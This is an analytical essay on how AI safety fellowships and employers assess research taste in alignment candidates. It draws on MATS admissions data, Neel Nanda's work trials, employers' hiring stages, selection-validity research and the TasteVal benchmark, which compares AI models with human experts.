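# Assessing research taste in candidates for alignment roles

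## What research taste is and what a test of it must measure

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. AI companies, non-profit groups and government institutes hire people for this work, and many of them want what researchers call research taste, which is judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Execution is carrying out the research once those decisions are made, by writing code, running experiments and debugging. Execution is fairly easy to test, because selectors can check whether a program runs, but taste has no standard test. Selectors have tried several substitutes, such as watching candidates do research for a few days, asking them to criticise research proposals, or asking them to predict how an experiment will come out. Most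 of the public evidence on how well these work comes from MATS, a fellowship that places junior AI safety researchers with mentors. Its summer 2026 round, the largest up to then, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors and ran for 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

### Where taste ends and execution begins

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, a researcher known for his work on what goes on inside neural networks, splits being a good researcher into two parts. Taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to approach them. He calls the other part technique, or execution. It is easy to see in a chemist, who has to know how to handle vials and pipettes. In machine learning it is less visible, and includes training models, working with programs that run across many computers, and even using a code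 editor well.

Olah's split doesn't quite settle where the design of a single experiment belongs, and other researchers put it in different places. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei lists four research skills and more or less equates taste with the first, coming up with a topic or choosing one. He groups experiment design with execution as the second. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares the taste of AI models with that of human experts, defines taste more broadly, as picking problems, choosing which experiments to run on them, and interpreting the results. It excludes only coding, debugging and running the experiments. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, uses a still broader definition. He sees taste in any open-ended research decision with no obvious right answer, including whether to pursue an odd result and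 which of many findings to put at the centre of a paper.

A test that gives candidates a fixed problem and asks them to propose experiments barely measures taste on Wei's definition, but covers two of the three parts on Jaffe and Sherburn's. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their own benchmark, which works this way, leaves out the choice of problem. The wider definition seems more useful for hiring, because a junior member of an alignment team makes small decisions every day and may not choose their own problem for a year. But someone good at the small decisions may be poor at choosing problems, and a single "taste score" would hide the difference. Nanda thinks the different sides of taste draw on the same knowledge, so getting better at one tends to help with the rest. That is an impression from mentoring, and a test that scored the sides separately could check it.

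A test of research taste has to separate the ability to choose a good experiment from the ability to carry it out. Suppose two candidates each get a week to find out whether a language model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Ana trains a classifier to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. She has it running in two days, tries forty variants, and hands in clean code and polished plots. But her test prompts are all about three times as long as her ordinary ones, so the classifier may have learned only to detect length, and none of her variants can rule that out. Ben spots the length problem on the first afternoon. He proposes comparing the model's behavior on twenty pairs of prompts, matched for length, that differ only in whether they look like a test. Either result would be worth knowing, but his script crashes and he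 has results for only four pairs by the end of the week.

Ana would rank first on a coding test, and a busy reviewer who read the two final reports might well rank her first too. A test of taste must rank Ben first, because a competent programmer who took over both projects would get a useful answer from Ben's in a day, but would only get the same useless answer from Ana's sooner.

Ben's advantage is only partly judgment. He may have noticed the length problem because he had seen it ruin somebody else's experiment. Olah writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that taste needs theoretical knowledge and some intimacy with the work. Any test of taste will therefore also measure knowledge of the field, and a selector who wants to find promising outsiders has to allow for that.

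### Why taste is slow to learn and hard to see

Researchers often find out within hours or days that an experiment was poorly designed, but they can take months or years to find out that they chose a poor problem. Olah estimates in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing one research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

An observer has the same trouble as the learner. Suppose one researcher's chosen problems pan out half the time and another's a quarter of the time, which is a very large difference in taste. If every project is an independent draw, the weaker chooser has about a 34% chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one over four projects each. Four projects may be more than a junior candidate has finished. The record is even less reliable than this calculation suggests, because a good problem fails when the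 researcher can't execute, and a strong supervisor can make a mediocre one succeed.

*Research Taste*, a short entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on a forum for alignment researchers, defines taste as the intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. A selector can't observe or grade that intuition directly, so they can only collect a candidate's decisions, preferably many, and compare each with some standard of what a good decision would have been.

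Olah suggests that learners write down a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and talk through the disagreements. The ratings are worse feedback than doing the research, but they come orders of magnitude faster. Several selection tests likewise use an expert's opinion in place of a result that would take a year to get.

In a reply collected in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his good work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah finds a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed don't send in replies. He also suspects that many PhD students would struggle to choose their own research direction from the start. A test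 scored by expert opinion may therefore catch bad judgment well enough but still mark down the rare candidate who sees something the experts have missed.

Researchers also disagree about how much of taste is learned. Wei compares research to sports or music, which people learn through practice. Nanda thinks taste is largely learned but that talent plays an important part, and he adds that taste from another field often transfers badly and sometimes brings harmful habits. These are experienced researchers' opinions, not measurements, but a selector still has to take a side. If taste is mostly learned, a test given today measures mainly how much research the candidate has already done, and a gifted newcomer from physics will look worse than a less talented candidate who already works in the field. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noted a similar difficulty in hiring generally. Their review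 of common selection methods, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explains that work samples don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skill after they are hired.

Employers still ask for taste. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025 and described taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. They expected demand for research taste to grow, and demand for junior people who mainly execute to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of that work.

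In a 2026 advertisement for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, OpenAI asks for "strong strategic and research taste", which it explains as the ability to prioritise well in domains with weak feedback loops. Weak feedback also makes taste hard to acquire and hard to check. The post is on the team that prepares for severe risks, and it concerns AI systems that speed up the development of their own successors. OpenAI considers it especially important that the people who do this work are "tasteful and strategic", because they must anticipate dangers that may not exist yet. The current wording suggests that "tasteful" refers to research taste rather than tact, although IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* passed on a suggestion in May that it might mean raising alarming findings without causing panic. The first quality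 OpenAI lists is being an exceptional technical executor. The advertised pay was $295,000 to $445,000 in May and is now $380,000 to $500,000.

### How to tell whether a test works

Psychologists who study hiring have a small vocabulary for judging tests, and the evidence on taste makes little sense without it.

Reliability is how consistent a measure's scores are when the rater, the items or the day changes. If one researcher gives a candidate's critique of a proposal 9 out of 10 and another gives it 3, the score depends more on the rater than on the candidate.

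The criterion is the later outcome against which a selector checks a score, such as a supervisor's rating after a year in the job. Validity is how well the score predicts what the selector cares about. It is usually given as a correlation between score and criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An exercise has high validity if the candidates who do best on it are mostly the ones their supervisors later rate highest. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same set questions, had the highest average validity of the common selection methods, at 0.42, while unstructured interviews averaged 0.19. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than four fifths of the variation in job performance unexplained, and there should be a reason for expecting a taste test to do much better.

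The reliability of the criterion limits how strongly any test can correlate with it. If two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at 0.5, even a perfect test would be expected to correlate with one supervisor's ratings at no more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as getting an offer. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. If that happens in seven out of ten pairs, the AUC is 0.7; random scores would give about 0.5.

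Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when the data cover only people who already passed a filter. In a team where everyone scored above 95% on the same coding test, the scores will hardly predict who does best, even if the test was excellent at keeping out people who can't code. Statisticians can correct for this, but it is easy to correct too much. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had taken the size of the correction from studies that followed applicants through hiring, where the effect is large, and applied it to all studies. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, where the effect is usually small. Sackett and colleagues' estimates were lower than the older ones partly because they removed this excess correction. A weak correlation among admitted researchers may therefore mean that the test is poor, or only that range restriction has weakened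 the correlation.

### The MATS admissions process of summer 2026

MATS (2026) gives an unusually full account of how it chose its fellows from about 2,200 applicants. The general application was open from mid-December to 18 January, and MATS scheduled the last decisions for early April. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then graded the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers research by experiment, the grades went into a composite score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to apply to particular mentor teams, which reviewed them, sometimes with interviews or work tests, and ranked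 the ones they would accept. About 120 people received offers, and about 63 more were put on a waiting list.

The formula assumes that research ability transfers only partly between areas. MATS multiplied the research skills grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the mentor teams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. On the four-point scale, an applicant with 4 for research skills and 3 for everything else would get a composite of 3.5 with directly relevant experience and 2.7 with distant experience. MATS chose the multipliers and weights by judgment, and *Are the composite weights right?* later tested them. No other multipliers predicted the mentors' choices noticeably better. Refitting the main weights to the data raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and weighting all five grades equally did as well as the official formula. The discount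 for distant experience therefore fits what mentors want, but the test doesn't show whether it fits who goes on to do good research, because the criterion was a place on a mentor team's list.

The composite also illustrates range restriction. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. Among the 791 who reached the mentor teams, including some MATS had advanced by other routes, the AUC was 0.68. Part of the drop comes from the narrower range of scores. The rest arises because the 0.82 is inflated by applicants whom the composite had shut out, who could not be ranked and so all counted as correct predictions. MATS considers 0.68 the less misleading figure.

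The composite also does not measure taste. The research skills grade summarises what applicants have done and how they present it, and a project looks much the same in an application whether the applicant or a supervisor chose it. MATS tried a separate written test for taste. MATS is also a fellowship whose mentors pick people to train for a summer, and a company filling a permanent post may want something different. Employers publish far less about how they choose. The hiring managers MATS interviewed said they relied most on having worked directly with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and neither produces a score that an outsider could check.

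## Work trials: watching candidates do research

In a work trial, a candidate does a piece of real or realistic research over anything from a few hours to a few weeks, and the selector judges the result. The selector learns a little of what someone who had worked with the candidate would already know, such as what they do when an experiment goes wrong. Trials differ a great deal in how many decisions they leave to the candidate. If the selector has already chosen the problem and the method, they won't see much of the candidate's taste.

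### Nanda's selection process

Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. He picks his MATS fellows through his own process, alongside the main admissions round. According to MATS, a research sprint already helped decide who joined him in the winter of 2023–24. He described the current version in detail in a 2025 call for applicants, and *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same phases and numbers for the following summer.

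The applicant chooses a problem in mechanistic interpretability and works on it for about 12 hours, or 20 at most. General reading and learning beforehand don't count towards the limit. Nanda publishes a long list of problems that interest him, but applicants can ignore it. They can also submit interpretability research they have already done, which he holds to a higher standard. Everyone submits a write-up with an executive summary, and he allows up to two extra hours for the summary.

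About 32 people go on to a five-week online exploration phase, with a stipend. For the first three weeks they work part time and mostly organise themselves, reading papers, going to talks and doing projects of a few days with other trainees. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about eight people to continue, based largely on the sprint. They spend 12 weeks in person writing papers, also in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week.

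Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. He wants to see a hypothesis about a model, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He values clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. Pragmatism includes trying the obvious method first, because applicants easily waste effort on an elaborate technique when a simple one would do. He doesn't say how to weight these qualities, so two selectors copying his process might well disagree about a shrewd project that is written up badly.

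Nanda also recommends that applicants use AI models for code, writing or anything else, because he wants to know how good they would be as working researchers, who have these tools. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output. Allowing AI should make the trial a better test of taste, since coding speed matters less. But a model can also suggest the hypothesis and the control experiment, and Nanda has no easy way to separate its judgment from the applicant's in the write-up.

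### Which parts of the trial show taste

Suppose an applicant suspects that a language model estimates the user's age and adjusts its answers to fit. By the sixth hour they have trained a classifier that predicts the user's age from the model's internal activity with 90% accuracy. Training the classifier was execution, but what they do next depends on taste. They might stop and write up the result. They might test the classifier on messages without words like "homework" and "pension", in case it has only picked up on those. They might also alter the internal signal and see if the answers change, to check whether the model uses the information at all. If the answers don't change, the applicant has perhaps four hours left and has to choose between tuning the classifier and dropping the idea.

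Nanda counts all of these decisions as taste. He adds that the skills behind them take very little time to use, even if they are slow to learn. That is probably why a 12-hour trial can show anything about taste, since even a short project contains several such decisions.

Readers can easily tell whether an applicant doubted their own result, because the write-up either contains the check for "homework" and "pension" or it doesn't. A change of direction is harder to see. An applicant who abandoned two ideas and succeeded with a third can present the third as the plan all along, and the reader won't know whether they dropped the first two after an hour or after eight. A rough dated log of the project would fix most of this and would take little effort to keep.

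Applicants in Nanda's trial choose their own problem, which is a real strength because most short tests leave out that part of taste. His list of suggested problems weakens the evidence somewhat, since picking well from an expert's list takes some judgment, but less than finding a good problem that isn't on it. He also says he will be more excited by applications close to his own interests. That makes sense for a supervisor, who has to stay involved with the project, but it means the score partly measures agreement with Nanda.

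Strong execution can hide weak judgment. Someone who runs six experiments in 12 hours has more chances of an interesting result than someone who runs two, and the successful experiment will fill most of the write-up. AI tools narrow this gap but don't close it. Good prose can also hide weak judgment, and Nanda openly rewards good prose, telling applicants not to rush the write-up. A reader can protect against both by asking whether each experiment seemed worth running before anyone knew the result. Ana's forty classifiers in the earlier example weren't worth running by that standard, however good the plots look.

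The sprint has a different weakness because two people share one project. If a pair drops a bad idea on the second day, assessors can't tell from the finished report which of them saw the problem. A trainee may therefore gain or lose a place because of their partner's ability rather than their own. After the sprint, a fellow's own taste is even harder to judge. Nanda regards lending fellows his taste as his main job as a supervisor, so the papers they write with him are partly evidence of his taste.

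### One project is one draw

Nanda warns applicants that his process is very noisy, even though he tries to judge potential as well as past work. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* makes the same point about selection generally. Even when interviewers set a trial task or spend a day with the candidate, they usually judge only a few hours of material.

If every applicant did two separate 12-hour projects, and Nanda's scores for the first correlated at 0.4 with his scores for the second, the reliability of a single project would be 0.4. Scores from one project could then correlate at no more than about 0.63, the square root of 0.4, with applicants' true level on whatever the projects measure. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the average score from *n* projects would have a reliability of 0.4*n* / (1 + 0.4(*n* − 1)), which is 0.57 for two projects and 0.73 for four. The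 0.4 is only an illustration, but it doesn't seem too pessimistic for research, where sensible ideas often fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

The sprint gives Nanda a second look at a candidate's research, but only for the 32 or so people who did well on the first project. An applicant whose good idea happened to fail in December doesn't get another chance until the next round. Shorter projects would let a selector see more attempts in the same number of hours, but they would leave less time for a project to go wrong in an interesting way, so a selector can't simply split 12 hours into six two-hour projects.

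### Two kinds of five-hour test

In summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a mentor team within MATS that set a five-hour take-home test in research engineering (building and running experiments). MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 applicants who completed it, and found almost no correlation between their scores and the composite. In a test like this, the employer supplies the problem and the candidate tries to solve it in the time allowed. Candidates still make good and bad decisions, such as what to try first or when to stop debugging, but they can't show that they would have picked a better problem, and they gain nothing by doubting that the task is worth doing.

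The Astra fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, also uses a five-hour test, but gives candidates much more freedom. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant writing as yeedrag (2025) describes being given only a research topic and having five hours to come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Two candidates with the same topic may test quite different hypotheses, and the assessor can compare their choices more fairly than Nanda can compare an ambitious project with a safe one.

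So the same five hours can test mainly execution or a good part of taste. But the Astra format still rewards speed, because a candidate who loses an hour to a broken software package loses a fifth of the test, compared with a twentieth of a 20-hour project. Some of the research groups that host Astra fellows also set written tasks. Yeedrag, who had prompts from two of them, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, says applicants may have to give their thoughts on a research agenda or propose new research questions. These tasks can test how applicants choose problems without requiring any code, but they don't show what applicants do when the data don't fit the plan.

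### What alignment employers ask for

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, has the longest trial that any of these employers currently describes in detail. Its *Research Scientist* advertisement lists a 72-minute programming assessment, a short call, two one-hour interviews and then a paid work trial of one to two weeks. Candidates who can't do the trial may be able to show their fit in another way.

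METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, seems to have shortened its trials. Its general call for interest, first posted in 2023 and still listed in 2026 (METR, 2026), describes one to three work tests, some under 45 minutes and some up to three hours, followed ideally by a trial of one to four weeks. METR's *Research Assistant* advertisement, also an older one, ends with a trial of a few weeks. According to METR's *Careers*, the in-person trial is now typically about two days, after a combination of coding screens, take-home tests and interviews. Two days is enough to watch someone plan an experiment and argue about it with colleagues, but rarely enough to see them discover that their approach was wrong and find a better one.

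The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hires for theoretical research with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles and a one-day onsite interview. The puzzles have the same limitation as the engineering test, because someone else has already decided that the question is worth answering. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Its *We're hiring* describes a take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours, closely tied to real work, and then typically three one-hour interviews. Its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advertisement lists much the same stages.

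The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives technical candidates two to four interviews and one or two skills assessments, such as technical interviews or take-home coding tests. Its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, for a post on the alignment red team, which looks for flaws in AI systems by attacking them, lists a research interview and a technical assessment as separate stages. Having both stages lets selectors notice a candidate like Ben, who reasons well about experiments but codes badly. They would probably overlook him if they saw only his unfinished project.

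The content of a trial also depends on the job. METR says it is mainly hiring for work that involves running evaluations, and that this calls for research execution and software engineering much more than research science. A trial for this work should test execution, and an outsider would be wrong to treat success in it as evidence of taste. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, describes no trial on its careers page, but it directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra. A three-month fellowship is rather like a very long trial, and an employer who knows the mentor can ask how it went.

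Long trials take a lot of time, which some candidates don't have. Nanda's stipend starts with the exploration phase, so applicants do the first 12 to 20 hours without pay. He acknowledges that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find time for the exploration phase. The hours also add up across programmes. By yeedrag's figures, applying to seven fellowships took about 61 hours and led to three offers. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a recent graduate reports spending 35 to 40 hours on a single MATS round, including 20 to 25 hours on written answers for nine mentor teams, eight of which turned the graduate down.

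Payment helps with part of this. METR pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers travel. But a parent with a job may be unable to take two weeks off however much the trial pays, so the applicant pool will include fewer such people. Fairness among applicants is also a problem. An applicant to Nanda with a free month can study as much as they like before starting the clock, and the 20-hour limit depends on their honesty.

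Nanda defends the long task by saying that it lets him find the best applicants, not only those who look good on paper. In one earlier cohort, five of his eight fellows had little experience of mechanistic interpretability. He also tries to make the task worth doing for those he rejects, some of whom have told him that it persuaded them to pursue research. The defence and the objection both seem right to me insofar as they concern different people. The task helps a gifted physicist with no publications but excludes a gifted engineer with two small children. A selector could keep most of the benefit by paying candidates for their hours and letting them spread the work over several weeks.

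### The audit of Nanda's trainees

The summer 2026 round made it possible to compare Nanda's trial with the MATS composite score on the same people. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found 23 of his trainees in the general admissions records. Mentor teams ranked five of the nine who had passed the composite filter and eight of the 14 who had not.

The rates were 56% for the nine who passed the filter and 57% for the 14 who didn't, so passing made no visible difference. The 14 weren't near misses, since their average composite was 2.12, against 2.87 for the nine. Mentors ranked only 19% of all the empirical-track applicants who reached them. They ranked 11% of another group of 118, whom MATS had sent forward because a language model recommended them to particular mentor teams other than Nanda's. Nanda's trial may have found eight good researchers whom the composite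 had missed, but these figures don't establish that.

Nanda's own list counts as a ranking, and MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes the rankings of the 14 mostly to his separate process. If that is right, the audit mainly shows that Nanda approved of people he had already chosen, and the result would have been much the same whether his judgment was excellent or merely consistent. Some of the rankings may have come from elsewhere, since he keeps only about eight people and 13 of the 23 had a ranking, though his list may have been longer than his number of places. In an earlier cohort, five trainees who did not get into his research phase found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part. Counting how many of the eight appeared on somebody else's list would be far more informative than the total.

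The two assessments also took place at different times. The general application closed about two weeks before the exploration phase began on 2 February, so the composite probably reflects very little of what the trainees did in that phase. Nanda made his final choice after five weeks of training and a sprint. Some trainees may have risen above the bar between January and March, in which case both verdicts were correct.

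The samples are also tiny. MATS's 95% confidence intervals run from 33% to 79% for the 14 and from 27% to 81% for the nine, so the comparison could have missed a large difference in either direction. MATS concludes that the composite correctly placed the 14 below its own bar, and that whether it missed real talent depends on what Nanda was looking for. To find out who was right, MATS could give the sprint reports to mentors who know neither verdict, or follow the later research of all 23.

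### How well work samples predict performance in other jobs

For decades, psychologists thought work samples were about the best selection method available. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, long the standard reference, gave them an average validity of 0.54, just ahead of structured interviews and tests of general mental ability at 0.51 each. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 revision lowered the estimates to 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for mental ability tests. Structured interviews fell only to 0.42, which put them first, ahead of job knowledge tests at 0.40.

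Excessive correction for range restriction explains much of the revision, but the estimate for work samples changed mainly because of better data. In 2005, Roth, Bobko and McFarland reexamined the older studies, found serious flaws in an influential early review, and arrived at the 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues adopted.

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.54 means that someone in the top half on the test has a 68% chance of being in the top half on the job. The chance is 64% at a validity of 0.42 and 61% at 0.33, compared with 50% for a coin flip. These gains are useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but they leave a lot of room for error in any single hire.

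The ranking of methods is less certain than the figures make it look. A 2016 update of the 1998 review used a different correction for range restriction and rated structured and unstructured interviews almost equally, while Sackett and colleagues found a wide gap between them. Most hiring managers can't judge which correction is right. Tyler Cowen and Daniel Gross argue in *Talent* that many of the discouraging interview studies covered unskilled interviewers filling routine entry-level jobs, and that a good interviewer looking for unusual people can do better.

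Research is harder to judge than routine work. An assessor who watches a mechanic repair an engine knows what a good repair is and can hear within a minute whether the engine runs, but nobody knows yet whether a candidate's interpretability project was the right one to do. Later job performance is also harder to measure. Most validity studies use supervisors' ratings, and a research supervisor who shares the selector's blind spots will confirm the selector's mistakes. Both differences suggest that a research trial would have a validity below 0.33. However, a 20-hour project followed by a two-week sprint is a far larger sample of the job than most work samples, which should make it more reliable. I would treat 0.33 as a reasonable starting guess, with a wide margin on both sides.

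Selectors could combine a trial with a structured interview by asking every candidate the same questions about the project they have just finished: what they tried and abandoned, which result they trust least, and what they would run with ten more hours. The answers would reveal the changes of direction that a polished write-up leaves out, and the interview would take less than an hour.

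## Trials in which someone else writes the code

Ben's good experiment produced almost nothing because his script crashed. A selector could prevent that by giving every candidate the same programmer, so that the candidate decides only what to run and how to interpret the results. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, separates these decisions from the coding more cleanly than any of the employers' trials. They built it to test AI models and recruited human experts only for comparison. Using the design on job candidates is a proposal, and no employer seems to have published an attempt.

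### One round of TasteVal

The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in ordinary language and reads reports but can't write or run experiment code. An AI agent called the Coder carries out each experiment on a single H100, a GPU widely used to train AI models. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a human or a model.

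Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret but published a similar one they didn't use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool of about five billion in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide, among other things, how often to repeat the Zulu.

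In the sample round, the Researcher first asks for a baseline in which each language gets an equal share and nothing is filtered. The Zulu text has to repeat more than four times to fill its share. An AI monitor approves the description because the Coder can carry it out without making research decisions. The Coder builds the selection, trains the model and scores it on a validation set and a separate test set. A second monitor checks the report for test scores and research advice. The Researcher then sees the validation score for each language and decides what to do next. If the model did badly on Zulu, the Researcher might clean the Zulu pages before repeating them, or repeat them less.

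This continues until the Researcher has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. GPU time counts only while the chip is working, so thinking and reading papers don't use any. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and can cancel it midway. The Researcher also marks one submission as official, and that submission's test score, which the Researcher doesn't see during the run, is the final result.

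The monitors keep the roles separate. Without them, a candidate could write "filter the data sensibly" and get credit for Claude's taste. The first monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague, dictate code or would reveal test data. Its verdicts matched Jaffe and Sherburn's on all 30 descriptions they checked. The Coder may not add experiments, change the Researcher's settings or explain the results. Another agent answers questions about the Coder's progress but gives no research advice.

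### The compute multiplier

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, so good judgment saves computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn score each run by how much it saves:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the reference expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the candidate needs to reach the same score

A candidate who takes 20 hours to reach the score the reference expert has at the end of the 40 hours gets a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. If a candidate does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the candidate's final score instead, so someone who ends the 40 hours with the score the expert had after ten gets 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.25 on another give √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71. An ordinary average would be 1.13, which would rank this uneven candidate above the expert.

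The scale works poorly at both ends. Candidates who never match the expert's first submission all get the same multiplier on that task, however different their results. Those who pass the expert's best score get credit for how soon they pass it, but not for how far. When scoring models, Jaffe and Sherburn extend the scale by adding a weaker and a stronger model as extra reference points. They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores speed and scales the final score so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's result gets 1. The performance multiplier is probably better for junior applicants, many of whom might fall below an expert's first attempt.

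The largest omission is still the choice of problem, since a candidate who would spend a year on a worthless question can score very well. The score also doesn't measure whether the candidate understands why a method worked.

The design might not even rank Ben above Ana. His matched prompts would be tested fairly, and her tidy code would no longer help her. But if the test prompts in the scoring data were also three times as long as the ordinary ones, her classifier would score very well. This kind of trial catches a bad inference only if whoever designed the task foresaw it and set up the scoring to penalize it.

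Separating the roles could also handicap a good researcher, who can't look through the code when a result seems odd. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. The separation may handicap a person who thinks by writing code more than it does a model.

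### How the experts worked

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They then worked with the same budgets and the same Coder as the models, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median expert worked 67 hours. A run cost $9,123 on average, counting salary at $119 an hour, GPU time and the AI agents.

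At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A multiplier of 1 therefore means matching the best of about three experts, so a selector who required at least 1 would reject most of the experts who attempted the tasks. If their results on a task followed a bell curve, the best of three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

For hiring, the most useful number would be the spread of experts' scores on the same task, because a trial can't help anyone choose between competent researchers if they all get the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" but give no figures for individual tasks. Their chart of the middle 40% of human runs pools all eight tasks, so it mixes differences between people with differences between tasks. The 24 experts also produced 24 runs, apparently one each, so it is unknown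 how reliably the design measures a person's ability. Testing that would require the same people to do several tasks.

The transcripts are more informative about how good experimenters behave. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring noise, which is how much the score changes when an experiment is repeated with a different random seed. If three runs that differ only in seed score 3.41, 3.44 and 3.42, a single score of 3.40 from a new method doesn't yet show an improvement. These experts later rejected any single-run improvement smaller than the noise. Human experts also typically changed one thing per experiment, so they knew what had caused a difference. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment. It seldom gave up on an idea partway through, and mostly cancelled because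 of bugs.

An assessor could look for the same habits in a candidate's log, which would provide evidence even when bad luck lowers the final score. But the habits aren't necessary for a good score. Fable 5.1 lacked them and still did at least about as well as the best experts, perhaps because TasteVal's scoring has little noise by design. The habits should matter more in research where a lucky result is harder to recognise.

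TasteVal also seems to reward combining known methods competently much more than originality. An AI model classified 72% of the experts' official submissions as new combinations of published methods, 20% as tuned versions of a known recipe and 8% as involving a real change to some component. It found no entirely new component in any human or model submission.

### The models' results and what they mean for hiring

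Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The table compares some leading models with the best expert attempts.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
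| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |

Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts, but its final results were only modestly better. It cost $282 per run, about a thirtieth of what an expert cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. An employer with a well-defined problem and a trustworthy score has little reason to pay a person to choose the experiments, and a trial that tests how well candidates do this measures a skill that is losing its value.

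Alignment researchers often lack a trustworthy score. To see how much the models depended on one, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks. In the new versions, the Researcher had no validation data and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never did these versions, so their results might have fallen just as far.

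Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score badly. Deciding how to measure progress is a large part of alignment research, and this version of the task makes candidates do it where the selector can see it. This version is probably better than the original for a selector who wants to know what a person would add to a team that already has strong models.

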